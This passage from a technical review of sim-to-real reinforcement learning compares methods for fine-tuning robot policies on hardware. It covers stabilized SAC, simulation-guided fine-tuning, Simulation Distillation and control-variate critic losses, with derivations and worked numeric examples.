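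Small steps cannot make up for inaccurate value estimates, however. According to *A Fast and Reliable Policy Improvement Algorithm* (2016), both its method and conservative policy iteration may fail to improve the policy if the error in evaluating it is very large. The paper's solution is to run the policy repeatedly from the current state until the value estimate is accurate enough. A simulator can restart from the same state many times, but a real car cannot be returned to the exact state it was in during a skid.

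Even the guarantee for small steps may not hold when the critic is a neural network. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) points out that no version of conservative policy iteration keeps its guarantee for each step under function approximation, where a formula or network estimates values instead of a table storing one value per state. Approximation errors can then make learning oscillate or diverge even with unlimited data.

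### Letting the critic catch up

The main remedy used by As and colleagues is to update the critic 20 times for each policy update. Updating the critic more often than the policy is an old idea. TD3, another off-policy algorithm, makes two critic updates per policy update by default.

They justify the delay with existing theory on learning at two speeds. Under a simplified argument of this kind, there is a limit to how much a wrong critic can distort a policy update.

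Let Q\* be the critic that would be right for the current policy, and let e be the tracking error, the distance between the actual critic and Q\* just after a policy update. Assume that every critic update multiplies this distance by a factor of at most q, which is less than 1. After M critic updates, the remaining error is at most

q^M · e

Next comes the policy update, which changes the policy's weights by h · g(Q), where h is the policy's learning rate and g(Q) is the direction that the critic recommends. Suppose that an error of one unit in the critic changes this direction by at most L units, so that L measures how sensitive the policy is to the critic. The difference between the actual update and the one that a correct critic would have produced is then

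h · ‖g(Q) − g(Q\*)‖ ≤ h · L · q^M · e

With q = 0.9, the share of the critic's error that remains at the time of the policy update falls quickly as M grows:

| Critic updates per policy update (M) | Remaining error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |

The derivation assumes that the critic is already fairly close to Q\* (locality), that the effect of small changes is proportional to their size (linearization), and that every critic update reduces the error by at least a fixed proportion (contraction). These are strong assumptions, and none is certain to hold for a neural network that has just moved from simulated to real physics. And if the buffer contains no transitions that show what happens after late braking, more updates won't teach the critic about it.

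The choice of q also makes a big difference. SAC's target network commonly moves only 0.5% of the way towards the critic at each update. If the critic overestimates every state by the same amount and γ = 0.99, even a critic that fits its targets perfectly removes only 0.005 × 0.01 of the error per update. That gives q = 0.99995, so 20 updates leave 99.9% of the error. Errors confined to a few states can disappear much faster, so q = 0.9 may be realistic for them.

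The delay can still help when q is close to 1, because it gives the critic more time over the long run. Say that every policy update moves the correct critic Q\* by a distance d. The tracking error then settles where the critic's progress between policy updates just offsets the next shift:

e = q^M · e + d, so e = d / (1 − q^M)

For q = 0.9, this is 10d with M = 1 and about 1.1d with M = 20. For q = 0.99995, it is 20,000d with M = 1 and about 1,000d with M = 20, a twentyfold improvement.

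A lower learning rate for the policy instead helps in later updates, because smaller policy steps mean a smaller d and the critic has less to adjust to. Within a single update, it shrinks the distortion and the useful part of the step by the same factor, so the step still points in the same wrong direction.

### Slower policy updates on the robots

For the hardware test, the team compared two versions of SAC on each robot, both starting with the same number of warm-start episodes. The first updated the policy once after every 20 critic updates and used a lower learning rate for the policy than for the critic. The second updated both equally often with the same learning rate. The first transferred successfully on all three robots, while the second was unstable and did not improve the policy on any of them.

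The two versions differ by more than a factor of 20. The slower version updates the policy once every 20 critic updates, so with 1,250 critic updates per episode, it changes the policy about 62 times between episodes instead of 1,250. Its policy learning rate was 0.00001. If the other version used 0.0003, the higher of the two rates in the team's simulated tests, each of its policy updates was about 30 times as large. Together, these differences would make the slower version's maximum policy change per episode about 600 times smaller. The hardware test changed both at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

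In simulation, As and colleagues varied M and the learning rate separately. They pre-trained policies for four robots, altered the simulator and fine-tuned with M = 1, 5, 10 or 20 at each learning rate. For the arm they replaced the cube with a soft ball, and for the Go1 and the humanoid Unitree G1 they reduced the floor's friction. The car learned to drive in a simplified "bicycle model" and then moved to a simulator with realistic tyre friction, which changes the model's equations as well as its parameters. Stability improved on all four robots as M increased and as the learning rate fell. TD3 behaved similarly, and its default of M = 2 was too low to prevent large drops in performance.

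Two of the settings tested in simulation move the policy about as far per critic update. One updates the policy every 20 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, and the other updates it at every step at 0.00001, so the average learning rates per critic update are 0.000015 and 0.00001. Comparing their results would indicate whether the critic needs a pause before each policy update or only needs the policy to change slowly. The paper discusses only the overall trend, not this comparison.

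Although 100 runs is a lot for physical robots, each setting on each robot got only three random seeds. If two settings were equally good, all three runs of one would beat all three runs of the other by chance in one comparison out of ten. A result on a single robot is therefore weak evidence. The evidence for slow policy updates is much stronger because the effect was large and appeared on three very different robots, as well as in simulation with two algorithms.

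### Warm starts on hardware

Zhou and colleagues had tested warm starts, in which the unchanged policy collects data before updates begin, where the physics stayed the same. On the real robots, As and colleagues compared runs that had a warm start with runs that began updating at once. In the warm starts, the policy collected 5,000 transitions on the arm (20 episodes), 5,000 on the Go1 (five episodes) and 1,250 on the car (five episodes, or about 21 seconds of driving).

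Without a warm start, the Go1 and the car performed much worse. The arm learned well either way, possibly because the pre-trained arm already approached the cube reliably, so its early data covered most of the task and its errors were largely limited to the grasp. A skidding car or a stumbling quadruped reaches unfamiliar states within a second or so, and each mistake affects what follows. Nobody has tested this explanation, and a different grasping task might well need a warm start.

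These runs used the team's standard settings, which include slow policy updates. Together with the previous comparison, they show that the Go1 and the car needed both slow updates and a warm start. Of these two measures, the arm needed only slow updates.

A warm start also takes up robot time. The arm collected data for its first 20 episodes with a policy that often failed, and this brought little benefit.

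### Mixing old data with new

The critic can also train on data from before fine-tuning began. The algorithm keeps this old data in one buffer and new data in another. Each transition in a training batch comes from the new buffer with probability α and otherwise from the old one. The team started at α = 0.5 and gradually raised it to 1, so by the end the critic trained only on new data.

The fixed share weights new transitions heavily. Suppose the old buffer contains a million transitions and the new one contains 250, after a single episode. At α = 0.5, the algorithm draws each new transition 4,000 times as often as each old one. If it pooled the two buffers instead, only one sampled transition in 4,000 would be new, and the critic would hardly adapt to the changed physics.

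In the main hardware test, the old data came from the real robots. Each experiment had four training trials in a row. The first used only its own data, and each later trial could also use data from all the earlier ones. Learning became faster and more reliable on all three robots as the data accumulated, with clear gains after only a few trials. This is useful because engineers usually repeat a training run many times while they get a robot to work, and they can reuse data they would otherwise throw away. But the fourth trial's learning curve doesn't include the training that came before it. If each trial takes 40 episodes, the fourth starts with data from 120 earlier episodes.

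A second test comes closer to the usual situation, in which an engineer has only simulated data. On the arm and the car, As and colleagues loaded the replay buffer from pre-training, without correcting the simulated transitions, and raised α from 0.5 to 1 over five episodes. Both robots learned faster and more stably than with a warm start.

The team's explanation is that the critic makes smaller errors on simulated data because it first learned from them. Including these data keeps its estimates from changing too abruptly when the first real transitions arrive. But the critic also learns incorrect dynamics from the simulated transitions, so training has to stop using them before they limit the final performance.

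For the arm, the comparison favours simulated data more than it should. The arm with simulated data began learning in the first episode, while the arm without it spent 20 episodes on a warm start that the earlier test had shown to be unnecessary. The comparison is fairer for the car, whose warm start took only five episodes.

Zhou and colleagues found that adding the old dataset to a warm start didn't help on average. This is consistent with the new result, because As and colleagues used old data instead of a warm start. Either may be enough to stabilize the critic at the beginning, in which case using both would add little.

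The starting value of α seems to matter less than changing it gradually. On the arm and the car, starting values of 0.1 and 0.9 both led to good final policies. Using more new data from the start improved performance sooner but made training less stable.

### Resuming training with all its parts

Some failures came from loading the pre-trained policy incorrectly rather than from physics. As and colleagues list three such mistakes that caused failures or large differences in performance during their early work. They did not run a controlled comparison for any of these mistakes, so the size of each effect is unknown.

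One mistake is to load the networks' weights without the state of the optimizer, the routine that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam, the most common optimizer, keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients and of their squares, and uses them to scale its steps. After a reset, Adam can use only the first new gradient, so its first step moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by about the full learning rate, however small the gradient. Many updates that would have been small are therefore large just as the critic starts training on unfamiliar data.

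Another mistake is to load the critic but not its target network. A newly initialized target network might output values near zero, so the critic's training target would be little more than the immediate reward. The critic then starts to unlearn its estimates, and the policy trained against it gets worse too. An engineer could easily mistake this for the effect of the sim-to-real gap.

The third problem is resetting SAC's temperature, the weight on its bonus for random actions. SAC adjusts the temperature during training, so after a long pre-training it may be far from its initial value. Resetting it abruptly changes how much the algorithm rewards randomness, which can make a pre-trained policy behave erratically.

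### Critic errors or forgetting?

The remedies that worked on the robots would also help if the policy were simply forgetting its skills, which Wołczyk and colleagues observed in games and on a simulated arm. A policy that changes less has less opportunity to forget. Old data can also protect against forgetting, because SAC updates the policy and the critic on states from the same buffers, so the policy keeps training on states where it used to do well. This is similar to the episodic memory that Wołczyk and colleagues tested.

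The measurements on the simulated car support the critic explanation more directly, but they don't show whether the critic's large errors cause the collapse or result from it. A policy that can no longer brake could produce such errors by repeatedly taking the car into states the critic hasn't been trained on.

An experiment in an altered simulator could separate the two. The experimenter would freeze the pre-trained policy, let it drive under the new physics, and train the critic until its errors were small. Fine-tuning would then start with ordinary SAC and equal updates. If the policy still collapsed while the critic stayed accurate, the critic's errors could not be the cause. Zhou and colleagues tried something similar without changing the physics, and performance still dropped at first, which suggests that an initially inaccurate critic isn't the only problem.

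## Guiding fine-tuning with values learned in simulation

As and colleagues stabilized fine-tuning by giving the critic time to learn how good each state is under the new physics. Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning (SGFT), which Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning*, avoids most of that learning. It takes its estimates of how good each state is from the simulator and uses real data only to learn which actions lead to better states.

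Suppose a robot arm has to hammer in a nail. The simulator models the impact and the friction along the nail inaccurately, so movements that worked in simulation may fail on the real nail. But a nail that is halfway in is still better than one that has barely entered the board. The value function learned in simulation, V_sim, contains this ranking. SGFT assumes that the ranking still holds after the dynamics change, even when the actions learned in simulation no longer work.

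### Shaped rewards and a short horizon

SGFT replaces the reward r(s) with a shaped reward:

r̄ = r(s) + γV_sim(s′) − V_sim(s)

The robot receives extra reward as soon as it reaches a state with a higher simulated value. If a movement raises V_sim from 50 to 52 and earns no ordinary reward, then with γ = 0.99 the shaped reward is 0.99 × 52 − 50 = 1.48. This is an example of potential-based reward shaping, a 1999 technique that adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ is a function of the state called the potential.

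Shaping of this kind normally has no effect on which policy is best. To see why, add up the shaped rewards over two steps:

[r₀ + γV_sim(s₁) − V_sim(s₀)] + γ[r₁ + γV_sim(s₂) − V_sim(s₁)] = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²V_sim(s₂) − V_sim(s₀)

The two terms with V_sim(s₁) cancel. Over H steps, all the intermediate values cancel in the same way, which leaves

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H V_sim(s_H) − V_sim(s₀)

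The last term does not depend on what the robot does next. As H grows, γ^H V_sim(s_H) shrinks to zero, provided V_sim is bounded. The shaped return then equals the ordinary return minus a constant, so the best policy is the same as without shaping, even if V_sim is completely wrong.

SGFT instead stops the sum after a few steps, so the final state's simulated value stays in the objective. If the robot can end up in either of two states whose simulated values differ by ten points, that difference contributes 9.6 points at H = 4, 3.7 at H = 100 and less than 0.001 at H = 1,000. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that, in episodes of finite length, shaping is sure to preserve the best policy only if every terminal state has a potential of zero. Yin and colleagues deliberately break this rule by giving the last of the H states its full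 simulated value.

They shorten the horizon because shaping alone may not speed up learning. In *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) explain that if the potential were the true optimal value function, the robot could act perfectly by looking one step ahead. A standard algorithm would still explore to work out the long-term effects of every action. Their own method lowers the discount factor and adds part of the guessed value of the next state to the reward.

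They illustrate it with a chain of ten states, comparing two guesses at the value function. One came from a policy that moved at random, and the other from a short-sighted policy that earned more from the starting state. When they halved the discount factor, only the random policy's values led to the best behaviour. These values rose and fell along the chain much as the optimal ones do, which mattered more than how well the policy itself performed.

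Cheng and colleagues restore the original discount factor as data accumulate, so a bad initial value estimate does no permanent harm. SGFT has no such schedule. In its real-robot experiments, H and V_sim stayed fixed, so any bias from the simulator remained.

### The algorithm

SGFT repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy on the real robot and record the transitions.
2. Replace each reward with the shaped reward.
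3. Update the policy to maximize the H-step objective from every state visited so far.

Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can perform the last step. Yin and colleagues built one version on SAC with H = 1, which makes the critic's training target r + γV_sim(s′) − V_sim(s). This target uses the fixed V_sim where ordinary SAC uses the critic's own estimate for the next state. An error in one of the critic's estimates therefore can't spread to others through the training target, which removes one step in the downward spiral that As and colleagues describe. The critic may still overestimate actions that the robot has rarely tried.

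In this version, the pre-trained policy first collects 20 real trajectories as a warm start. The critic then restarts from random weights, while the policy keeps its weights from simulation. A learned model of the dynamics, also pre-trained in simulation, continues to learn from the real data. It predicts the outcomes of actions that the robot didn't take, and V_sim scores the predicted states. The model generates five synthetic transitions from each sampled real state, so a batch of 256 grows to 1,536.

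The other version plans with TD-MPC2, an existing algorithm that learns a dynamics model and a critic. Before each action, it uses the model to search for a good sequence of actions, then performs only the first. Yin and colleagues froze its critic after training in simulation and set H = 4.

### When the simulator's values are a safe guide

The theory behind SGFT depends on a condition called improvability, which Cheng and colleagues introduced. V_sim is improvable in the real environment if, for every state s,

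maxₐ { r(s) + γE[V_sim(s′)] } ≥ V_sim(s)

where s′ is the real state that follows action a. In other words, the robot always has an action with a shaped reward of at least zero on average. The simulator satisfies this condition by construction, because V_sim is the value of a policy that works there.

If the condition holds, a robot that always takes the best such action will earn a return of at least V_sim(s) in reality. This is because the shaped rewards telescope over an infinite horizon, adding up to the real return minus V_sim(s), and none of them is negative on average.

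Yin and colleagues use a pendulum with a motor at its pivot to explain why real systems might meet the condition. Let φ be its angle from upright, ω its angular velocity, and a the motor's torque, expressed as an angular acceleration. In one time step Δt, the velocity changes as follows:

Simulator: ω′ = ω + Δt · [(g/l) sin φ + a]

Reality: ω′ = ω + Δt · [(g/l) sin φ + a + e(φ, ω)]

Here g is gravity, l is the length of the arm, and e is a force the simulator leaves out, such as friction. If the simulated policy applies torque a, the real motor can apply a − e, and the pendulum moves exactly as it did in simulation. The right torque may be completely different from the simulated one, but every simulated movement remains possible, so V_sim is improvable however large e is.

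This argument holds only if the motor has unlimited strength. Suppose that g/l = 10, the motor can supply at most 6 in either direction, and the force missing from the simulator is a constant 2 that pushes the pendulum away from upright. When the pendulum is at rest at 30°, gravity contributes 5. In the simulator, the motor can overcome this and lift the pendulum back up. In reality, gravity and the missing force add up to 7, so the pendulum falls even at full torque.

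Suppose V_sim is 50 in this position, the immediate reward is 0, and the best state the real pendulum can reach next has a simulated value of 49. The largest shaped reward is then 0.99 × 49 − 50 = −1.49, so the improvability condition fails. The pendulum might still reach upright by falling all the way round and coming up on the other side, where the force helps, but a planner that looks only four steps ahead won't find this route.

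Friction limits a walking robot in a similar way. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, a robot moving at one metre per second can in principle stop within about six centimetres. With a coefficient of 0.05, it needs a metre, however strong its motors are. If V_sim ranks brisk walking highly half a metre from the top of a staircase, that ranking is wrong on the slippery floor, and following it will send the robot over the edge.

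Improvability can also fail when the ranking is right, because it implies that V_sim never exceeds the best value attainable in reality. If a state is worth 100 on firm ground and at most 90 on the slippery floor, V_sim can't be improvable on the slippery floor. This failure may be harmless, because subtracting a constant c from V_sim raises every shaped reward by (1−γ)c without changing which actions are best over a fixed number of steps. At γ = 0.99, subtracting one point restores the condition if the best shaped reward is never below −0.01. The pendulum's −1.49 would require subtracting 149 points, which exceeds the whole range of values if they run from 0 to 100.

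For random dynamics, Yin and colleagues require only that some real action produce the same expected next state as the simulated policy. That isn't quite enough. If a robot's foot lands ten centimetres to the left of a narrow beam half the time and ten centimetres to the right the other half, the robot falls every time, even though the foot's average position is on the beam.

### What the error bound gains

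Before SGFT, there were already bounds on the loss from planning H steps ahead with an imperfect terminal value. Let ε be the largest error in that value. If the planner knows the dynamics exactly, *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) shows that its policy falls short of the best one by at most

2γ^H ε / (1 − γ^H)

Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots (2020), in *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, extended this to learned models, whose errors do more harm as H increases. Leaving out constants, Yin and colleagues compare that result with their own bound for an improvable V_sim:

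Earlier bound: αHγ/(1−γ) + εγ^H/(1−γ^H)

SGFT bound: αHγ/(1−γ) + εγ^H

Here α is an upper limit on the L1 difference between the learned model's transition probabilities and the real ones. The two bounds differ only by the factor 1/(1−γ^H), which equals 1 + γ^H + γ^(2H) + … and accounts for a planner making a new mistake every H steps forever. If V_sim is improvable, the error counts only once instead of accumulating every H steps, because a policy that follows V_sim earns at least the return that V_sim predicts.

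The difference is largest for short horizons. Take γ = 0.99, values between 0 and 100, a perfect model and ε = 5:

| Horizon H | 1/(1−γ^H) | Earlier bound, with its factor of 2 | SGFT bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 990 | 4.95 |
| 4 | 25 | 244 | 4.80 |
| 25 | 4.5 | 35 | 3.89 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 5.8 | 1.83 |

At H = 1 and H = 4, the horizons used on the real arm, the earlier bound is far above the largest possible loss, while the new one is informative. The new bound does not improve the term for model error. With rewards between 0 and 1 and α = 0.001, the constants in the proof give a loss from model error of up to about 10 points for H = 1 and 39 for H = 4. This is another reason to keep the horizon short when the model is learned.

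All of this depends on improvability, which nobody measured on the robot. Yin and colleagues offer indirect evidence for it from experiments in which an arm with H = 1 followed V_sim greedily and still reached its goals.

### Five tasks on a real arm

Those experiments used a Franka arm that received five commands a second. In the hammering task, the arm had to strike a nail hard and repeatedly against high, uneven friction. In the insertion task, it had to fit a table leg into a hole. The team enlarged the table by 8% so that the leg would go in without twisting. In the other three tasks, the arm had to push a puck, a towel or a squishy ball to the edge of a table without letting it fall off. The simulator represented the towel and the ball as pucks, so no parameter settings could have reproduced them. Each attempt took 40 or 50 steps, or eight to ten seconds.

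The pre-trained policies performed poorly on all five tasks, even though the hammering simulator had varied the nail's damping and the hammer's mass over a tenfold range. Policies with memory did not solve the problem, nor did methods that estimated the simulator's parameters from a little real data.

SGFT reached 100% success on hammering and pushing within an hour of fine-tuning, and 70% on insertion within two hours. The standard fine-tuning methods included SAC, TD-MPC2 and IQL with the original long-horizon objective, as well as RLPD, which trained a policy from scratch using earlier data. These methods learned more slowly and ended with lower success rates, and their performance dropped sharply for periods during training.

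The comparison between the two versions of TD-MPC2 is more informative. Both learned a model and planned with it, but only the SGFT version kept the simulator's values fixed, and it did better. For SAC, Yin and colleagues also tested the shaped reward with the usual infinite horizon. It did worse than SGFT, consistent with Cheng and colleagues' warning that shaping alone may not help. However, SGFT with SAC also trained on synthetic transitions, which Yin and colleagues don't mention for the infinite-horizon version, so the shorter horizon may account for only part of the improvement.

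The team varied H only in simulation, using altered versions of familiar benchmark tasks that Du and colleagues published in 2021. H hardly affected a walking figure, but it made a large difference when a simulated robot had to put a peg attached to a rope into a hole. Yin and colleagues had expected this, because inserting the peg takes precise movements and is more sensitive to errors in the pre-training environment. A longer horizon gives more weight to rewards from the target environment, so it might also help with the real table leg, but they didn't test this.

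### Simulation Distillation

SGFT needs a numerical reward at every step, which is hard to calculate from a camera image, so Yin and colleagues tracked the objects with visual markers or by their colour in depth images. Levy and colleagues, several of whom had worked on SGFT, removed the need for this reward with Simulation Distillation (SimDist). It transfers a whole world model from the simulator. This model is a set of networks that predict what will happen and how good it will be.

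The pre-training has three stages:

1. Train an expert policy in simulation with access to exact information, such as object positions and contact forces. Save its value function and several weaker versions of the policy from earlier in training.
2. Generate varied data by running the expert and the weaker policies, with random disturbances to their actions for short periods. The simulator supplies the rewards, and the expert's value function labels every state.
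3. Train the world model on these data. An encoder compresses the robot's observations into a short list of numbers, the latent state. Other networks predict later latent states, rewards and values, and suggest actions.

On the real robot, a planner generates hundreds of candidate action sequences, predicts where each would lead, and scores it by

r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γ^(T−1) r̂_(T−1) + γ^T V̂(z_T)

where hats mark predictions and z_T is the last predicted latent state. This has the same form as SGFT's objective without the constant V_sim(s₀). The planner looks five steps ahead on the robot arm, which is one second, and 25 steps on the quadruped, which is half a second.

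Levy and colleagues fine-tune only the network that predicts later latent states. It learns by comparing its predictions with the latent states that the encoder computes from the next real observations, so it needs no real rewards. The encoder has to stay fixed because the reward and value networks work only with the kind of latent states they were trained on. When the team let the encoder change during fine-tuning, the robot could no longer do the task. Performance also collapsed when they let the value function change, which they attribute to forgetting.

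The method needed a large and varied set of simulated data. In simulated tests, the full method succeeded in 90% of peg insertions and 85% of attempts to attach a table leg. With a tenth of the data, success fell to 6% and 2%. With the full amount of data, all of it from the expert, success was 10% and 5%. A planner considers many bad actions, and a model trained only on good ones can't predict where the bad ones lead.

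### Slippery panels, foam and furniture

To make a slippery floor like the one in the earlier examples, the team covered two sloping panels with Teflon and wrapped the feet of a real quadruped, a Unitree Go2, in thermoplastic. The robot had to walk 1.82 metres on the panels. In another task, it crossed three metres of overlapping memory foam. The team tested each method five times at each of three speeds, after 36 minutes of real data on the slope and 32 minutes on the foam.

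| Method | Slope: successes | Slope: mean distance | Foam: successes | Foam: mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimDist before fine-tuning | 0 of 15 | 0.68 m | 5 of 15 | 2.36 m |
| SimDist after fine-tuning | 14 of 15 | 1.81 m | 15 of 15 | 3.00 m |
| Imitation policy before fine-tuning | 3 of 15 | 1.18 m | 4 of 15 | 2.02 m |
| IQL after fine-tuning | 0 of 15 | 0.28 m | 6 of 15 | 1.97 m |
| RLPD after fine-tuning | 0 of 15 | 0.34 m | not tested | not tested |

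IQL and RLPD both started from the imitation policy, which had learned to copy the expert in simulation. On the slope, both ended up covering less than a third of the distance that the imitation policy covered before fine-tuning. On the foam, RLPD made the robot so unstable that the team did not evaluate RLPD there. SimDist performed worse than the imitation policy on the slope before fine-tuning, so its success there can't be due to a better starting point.

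The result also shows that values learned in simulation can remain useful on a very slippery surface, at least for a robot walking at half a metre per second or less. The fine-tuned model predicted the slipping that the original model had missed. On one slope trial held out of training, fine-tuning reduced the prediction error from 0.076 to 0.019. With better predictions, the planner chose different movements, although it still scored them the same way.

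For the manipulation tasks, a UR5e arm with three cameras had to insert a peg and thread a table leg into a hole. Each task had a narrow version, with starting positions inside a 2 cm by 2 cm area, and a wide version, with a 35 cm by 35 cm area. SimDist typically reached about twice the success rate of any competing method, and its lead was greater in the wide versions.

SGFT, one of those competitors, avoided the collapses common in standard fine-tuning, as SimDist did, but it improved much more slowly. Levy and colleagues attribute SimDist's faster improvement to its world model, which lets the planner compare many actions that the robot has never tried. In this comparison, SGFT had to learn from camera images instead of the measured object positions used in its original setting, so its slow progress may partly reflect the difficulty of learning from images.

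Levy and colleagues acknowledge that the frozen value function limits how much SimDist can improve. If it gives two good real trajectories the same score, better predictions won't help the planner choose between them. The researchers suggest that near-perfect success may require updating parts of the value function, but their attempt to let it change caused a collapse.

### Whether stabilized SAC would do as well

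Both methods add considerable complexity. SGFT with SAC needs a frozen value network and a learned dynamics model, while SimDist needs a large simulated dataset, several networks and a planner fast enough to run on the robot. Yin and colleagues also found that every method they tested, including their own, was time-consuming to tune for the real world.

As and colleagues cite SGFT and set out to fix the same drop in SAC's performance "without additional algorithmic complexity". Their success with standard SAC weakens the case for SGFT, because the SAC that collapsed in Yin and colleagues' experiments may simply have had unsuitable settings. In describing those experiments, Yin and colleagues don't mention slowing the policy's updates relative to the critic's.

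None of these published experiments compares stabilized SAC directly with SGFT or SimDist. As and colleagues ran neither method, and the tasks differ too much to compare results across papers. Their arm lifted a cube, which may be much easier than hammering in a nail or inserting a table leg.

The methods probably suit different amounts of real data. With half an hour of experience, a robot may be unable to learn long-term values from scratch, so reusing values learned in simulation should help. With more data, stabilized SAC can correct values that were wrong in simulation, whereas SGFT and SimDist keep them. A fair test would start all three from the same simulated training on the same robot, tune each with equal effort, and run long enough to see whether SAC overtakes the others. It should include a task in which the motors are too weak to reproduce the simulated movements, because frozen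 values are most likely to be wrong there.

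## Using inaccurate simulated data during fine-tuning

SGFT and SimDist take values from the simulator and rely on real transitions for the rest of their learning. A simulator can also keep running during fine-tuning and supply the critic with many simulated transitions for every real one. These are easy to generate, but they follow the simulator's inaccurate dynamics. As and colleagues dealt with this on their robots by gradually removing the simulated data from training. Hemo and colleagues keep using it throughout fine-tuning and correct for its errors.

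### Mixing and reweighting

The simplest approach is to train the critic on both kinds of data at once, with a weight α on the simulated part:

α · E_sim[δ²] + (1 − α) · E_real[δ²]

Here δ = Q(s, a) − (r + γV̄(s′)) is the difference between the critic's estimate and its training target, and V̄ is the target network's estimate of a state's value. The extra data reduce variance because the critic no longer depends on the few states that the real robot visited. *Sim and Real* (2021) analysed a mixing strategy that sets the share of real samples in training separately from the rate at which the robot collects them. This strategy needed far fewer real samples than the common one, which uses the same rate for both.

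Training on inaccurate simulated data biases the critic's value estimates. Suppose a robot pushes back with a hind leg, and the next state is worth 60 on the simulator's firm floor but 40 on the real, slippery one. With γ = 0.99 and no immediate reward, the two targets are 59.4 and 39.6. If both are weighted equally (α = 0.5), the squared error is lowest at their average, 49.5, which is 9.9 too high for the real floor. More data won't remove this bias. If both datasets contain the same states and actions equally often, the critic learns the values for an imaginary floor that is firm on half of all steps.

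Importance weighting removes this bias by multiplying each simulated squared error by

P_real(s, a, s′) / P_sim(s, a, s′)

so that transitions count in proportion to how often they occur in reality. But if both environments are deterministic, this leaves nothing to learn from. Say the push always moves the foot to s₁ on the real floor and to s₂ in the simulator. Every simulated transition ends in s₂, which never happens in reality, so its weight is 0. The real outcome, s₁, would have an infinite weight, but the simulator never produces it.

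A little randomness in the dynamics makes the weights finite but hardly more useful. If the foot's landing position has a standard deviation of one millimetre in both the simulator and the real environment, and the averages differ by three millimetres, the mean squared weight is e⁹, or about 8,100. A million simulated transitions are then worth roughly 120 real ones, or less than one if the averages differ by five millimetres.

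### Control variates

A control variate is a quantity with a known average that varies together with the quantity one wants to estimate. Suppose a team wants to know a fixed policy's average return on the slippery floor but has time for only four real episodes. It also runs the simulator once from each of the same four starting positions:

| Starting position | Real return | Simulated return |
|---|---|---|
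| 1 | 45 | 65 |
| 2 | 43 | 70 |
| 3 | 51 | 80 |
| 4 | 61 | 85 |
| Average | 50 | 75 |

The team then runs the simulator from a million random starting positions and gets an average of 70. The four positions were therefore easier than usual, by five points in the simulator, and the real average of 50 is probably too high as well. The corrected estimate is

50 − λ(75 − 70) = 46, with λ = 0.8

The simulator overestimates the return by more than 20 points, but this does no harm because the correction uses only the difference between two simulated averages. For any fixed λ, this difference is zero on average.

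The best λ is the covariance of the real and simulated returns divided by the variance of the simulated returns, which is 0.8 here. Using it multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of return. Here ρ is about 0.9, so the variance falls to 0.19 of its original value, and four real episodes are about as informative as 21 without the simulator. The benefit shrinks quickly as the correlation falls. At ρ = 0.7 the variance is only about halved, and the textbook chapter *Variance Reduction Techniques* concludes that substantial gains require a rather high correlation. Estimating λ from the same samples also adds a small bias, according to PyApprox's software tutorial *Control Variate Monte Carlo*, and with only four episodes the value of 0.8 is a rough estimate.

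Others had used control variates in reinforcement learning with two simulators of different accuracy. Khairy and Balaprakash (2023), in *Multi-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, used them to estimate action values, and *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (2025) applied them to the policy gradient. Hemo and colleagues use control variates in the critic's loss, so their method works with standard algorithms such as SAC.

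### The critic's loss

Their algorithm, CV-Qmix, needs a second error that measures the critic against the simulator's prediction:

δ_sim(s, a) = Q(s, a) − (r + γE[V̄(s̃′)])

where s̃′ is the next state in the simulator. With δ_real for the ordinary error on a real transition, the loss is

L = E_real[δ_real²] − λE_real[δ_sim²] + λE_sim[w · δ_sim²]

Each term corresponds to one of the averages in the four-episode example:

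| Term | Data | Counterpart in the example |
|---|---|---|
| E_real[δ_real²] | Real transitions | Real average, 50 |
| E_real[δ_sim²] | Simulated outcomes of the same states and actions | Matching simulated average, 75 |
| E_sim[w · δ_sim²] | A much larger set of purely simulated transitions | Simulator's overall average, 70 |

The weight w(s, a) = P_real(s, a) / P_sim(s, a) is needed because the robot visits some states more often in reality than in simulation. It is less extreme than the weight for whole transitions because it leaves out the next state. If the hind-leg push is equally common in both environments, w is 1 even though the foot never lands in the same place in both.

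The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy in both environments and store the transitions in separate buffers.
2. For each real transition (s, a, s′), reset the simulator to s, apply a, and store the simulated next state alongside the real one. If the simulator is random, do this several times.
3. Train a classifier to distinguish real state-action pairs from simulated ones. If it gives a pair a 60% probability of being real, the estimate of w is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.
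4. Update the critic with the loss above, and the policy as in ordinary SAC.
5. Move λ slightly towards the covariance of δ_real² and δ_sim² divided by the variance of δ_sim². It starts at 0, so at first the critic learns only from real data.

Two safeguards keep the loss stable. The first drops both simulated terms for any pair with w above 3. For example, a skidding robot reaches states that the simulated one rarely visits, and there the critic learns from real data alone. Dropping these pairs doesn't introduce bias, because both terms lose the same ones. The second safeguard sets the loss to zero whenever it would be negative, which can happen because of the minus sign. Hemo and colleagues found that this improved performance. But a loss held at zero has no gradient, so the algorithm skips those updates, which may bias the gradient.

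### What the theorem guarantees

Hemo and colleagues prove two main results for the loss without that second safeguard. The expected gradient is the same as with real data alone for any λ, and at the best λ its variance is no larger than with real data alone. A poor simulator therefore makes the gradient noisier if λ is badly chosen but, unlike mixing, doesn't pull the critic towards the wrong values.

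The proof assumes that w is known exactly, that the samples are independent, and that every state-action pair that occurs in reality can also occur in the simulator. In practice, a classifier estimates w, and its errors can reintroduce some bias. Consecutive steps of a walking robot are also far from independent. The algorithm chooses λ using the losses, which take less computation than the gradients in the theorem. Even if all the assumptions held, the theorem would apply only to single critic gradients, so the policy's performance could still drop during fine-tuning.

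The simulator also can't remove all the variance. With n real transitions and unlimited simulated data, the gradient's variance is

(1/n) · (Var[b − λb̃] + σ_T²)

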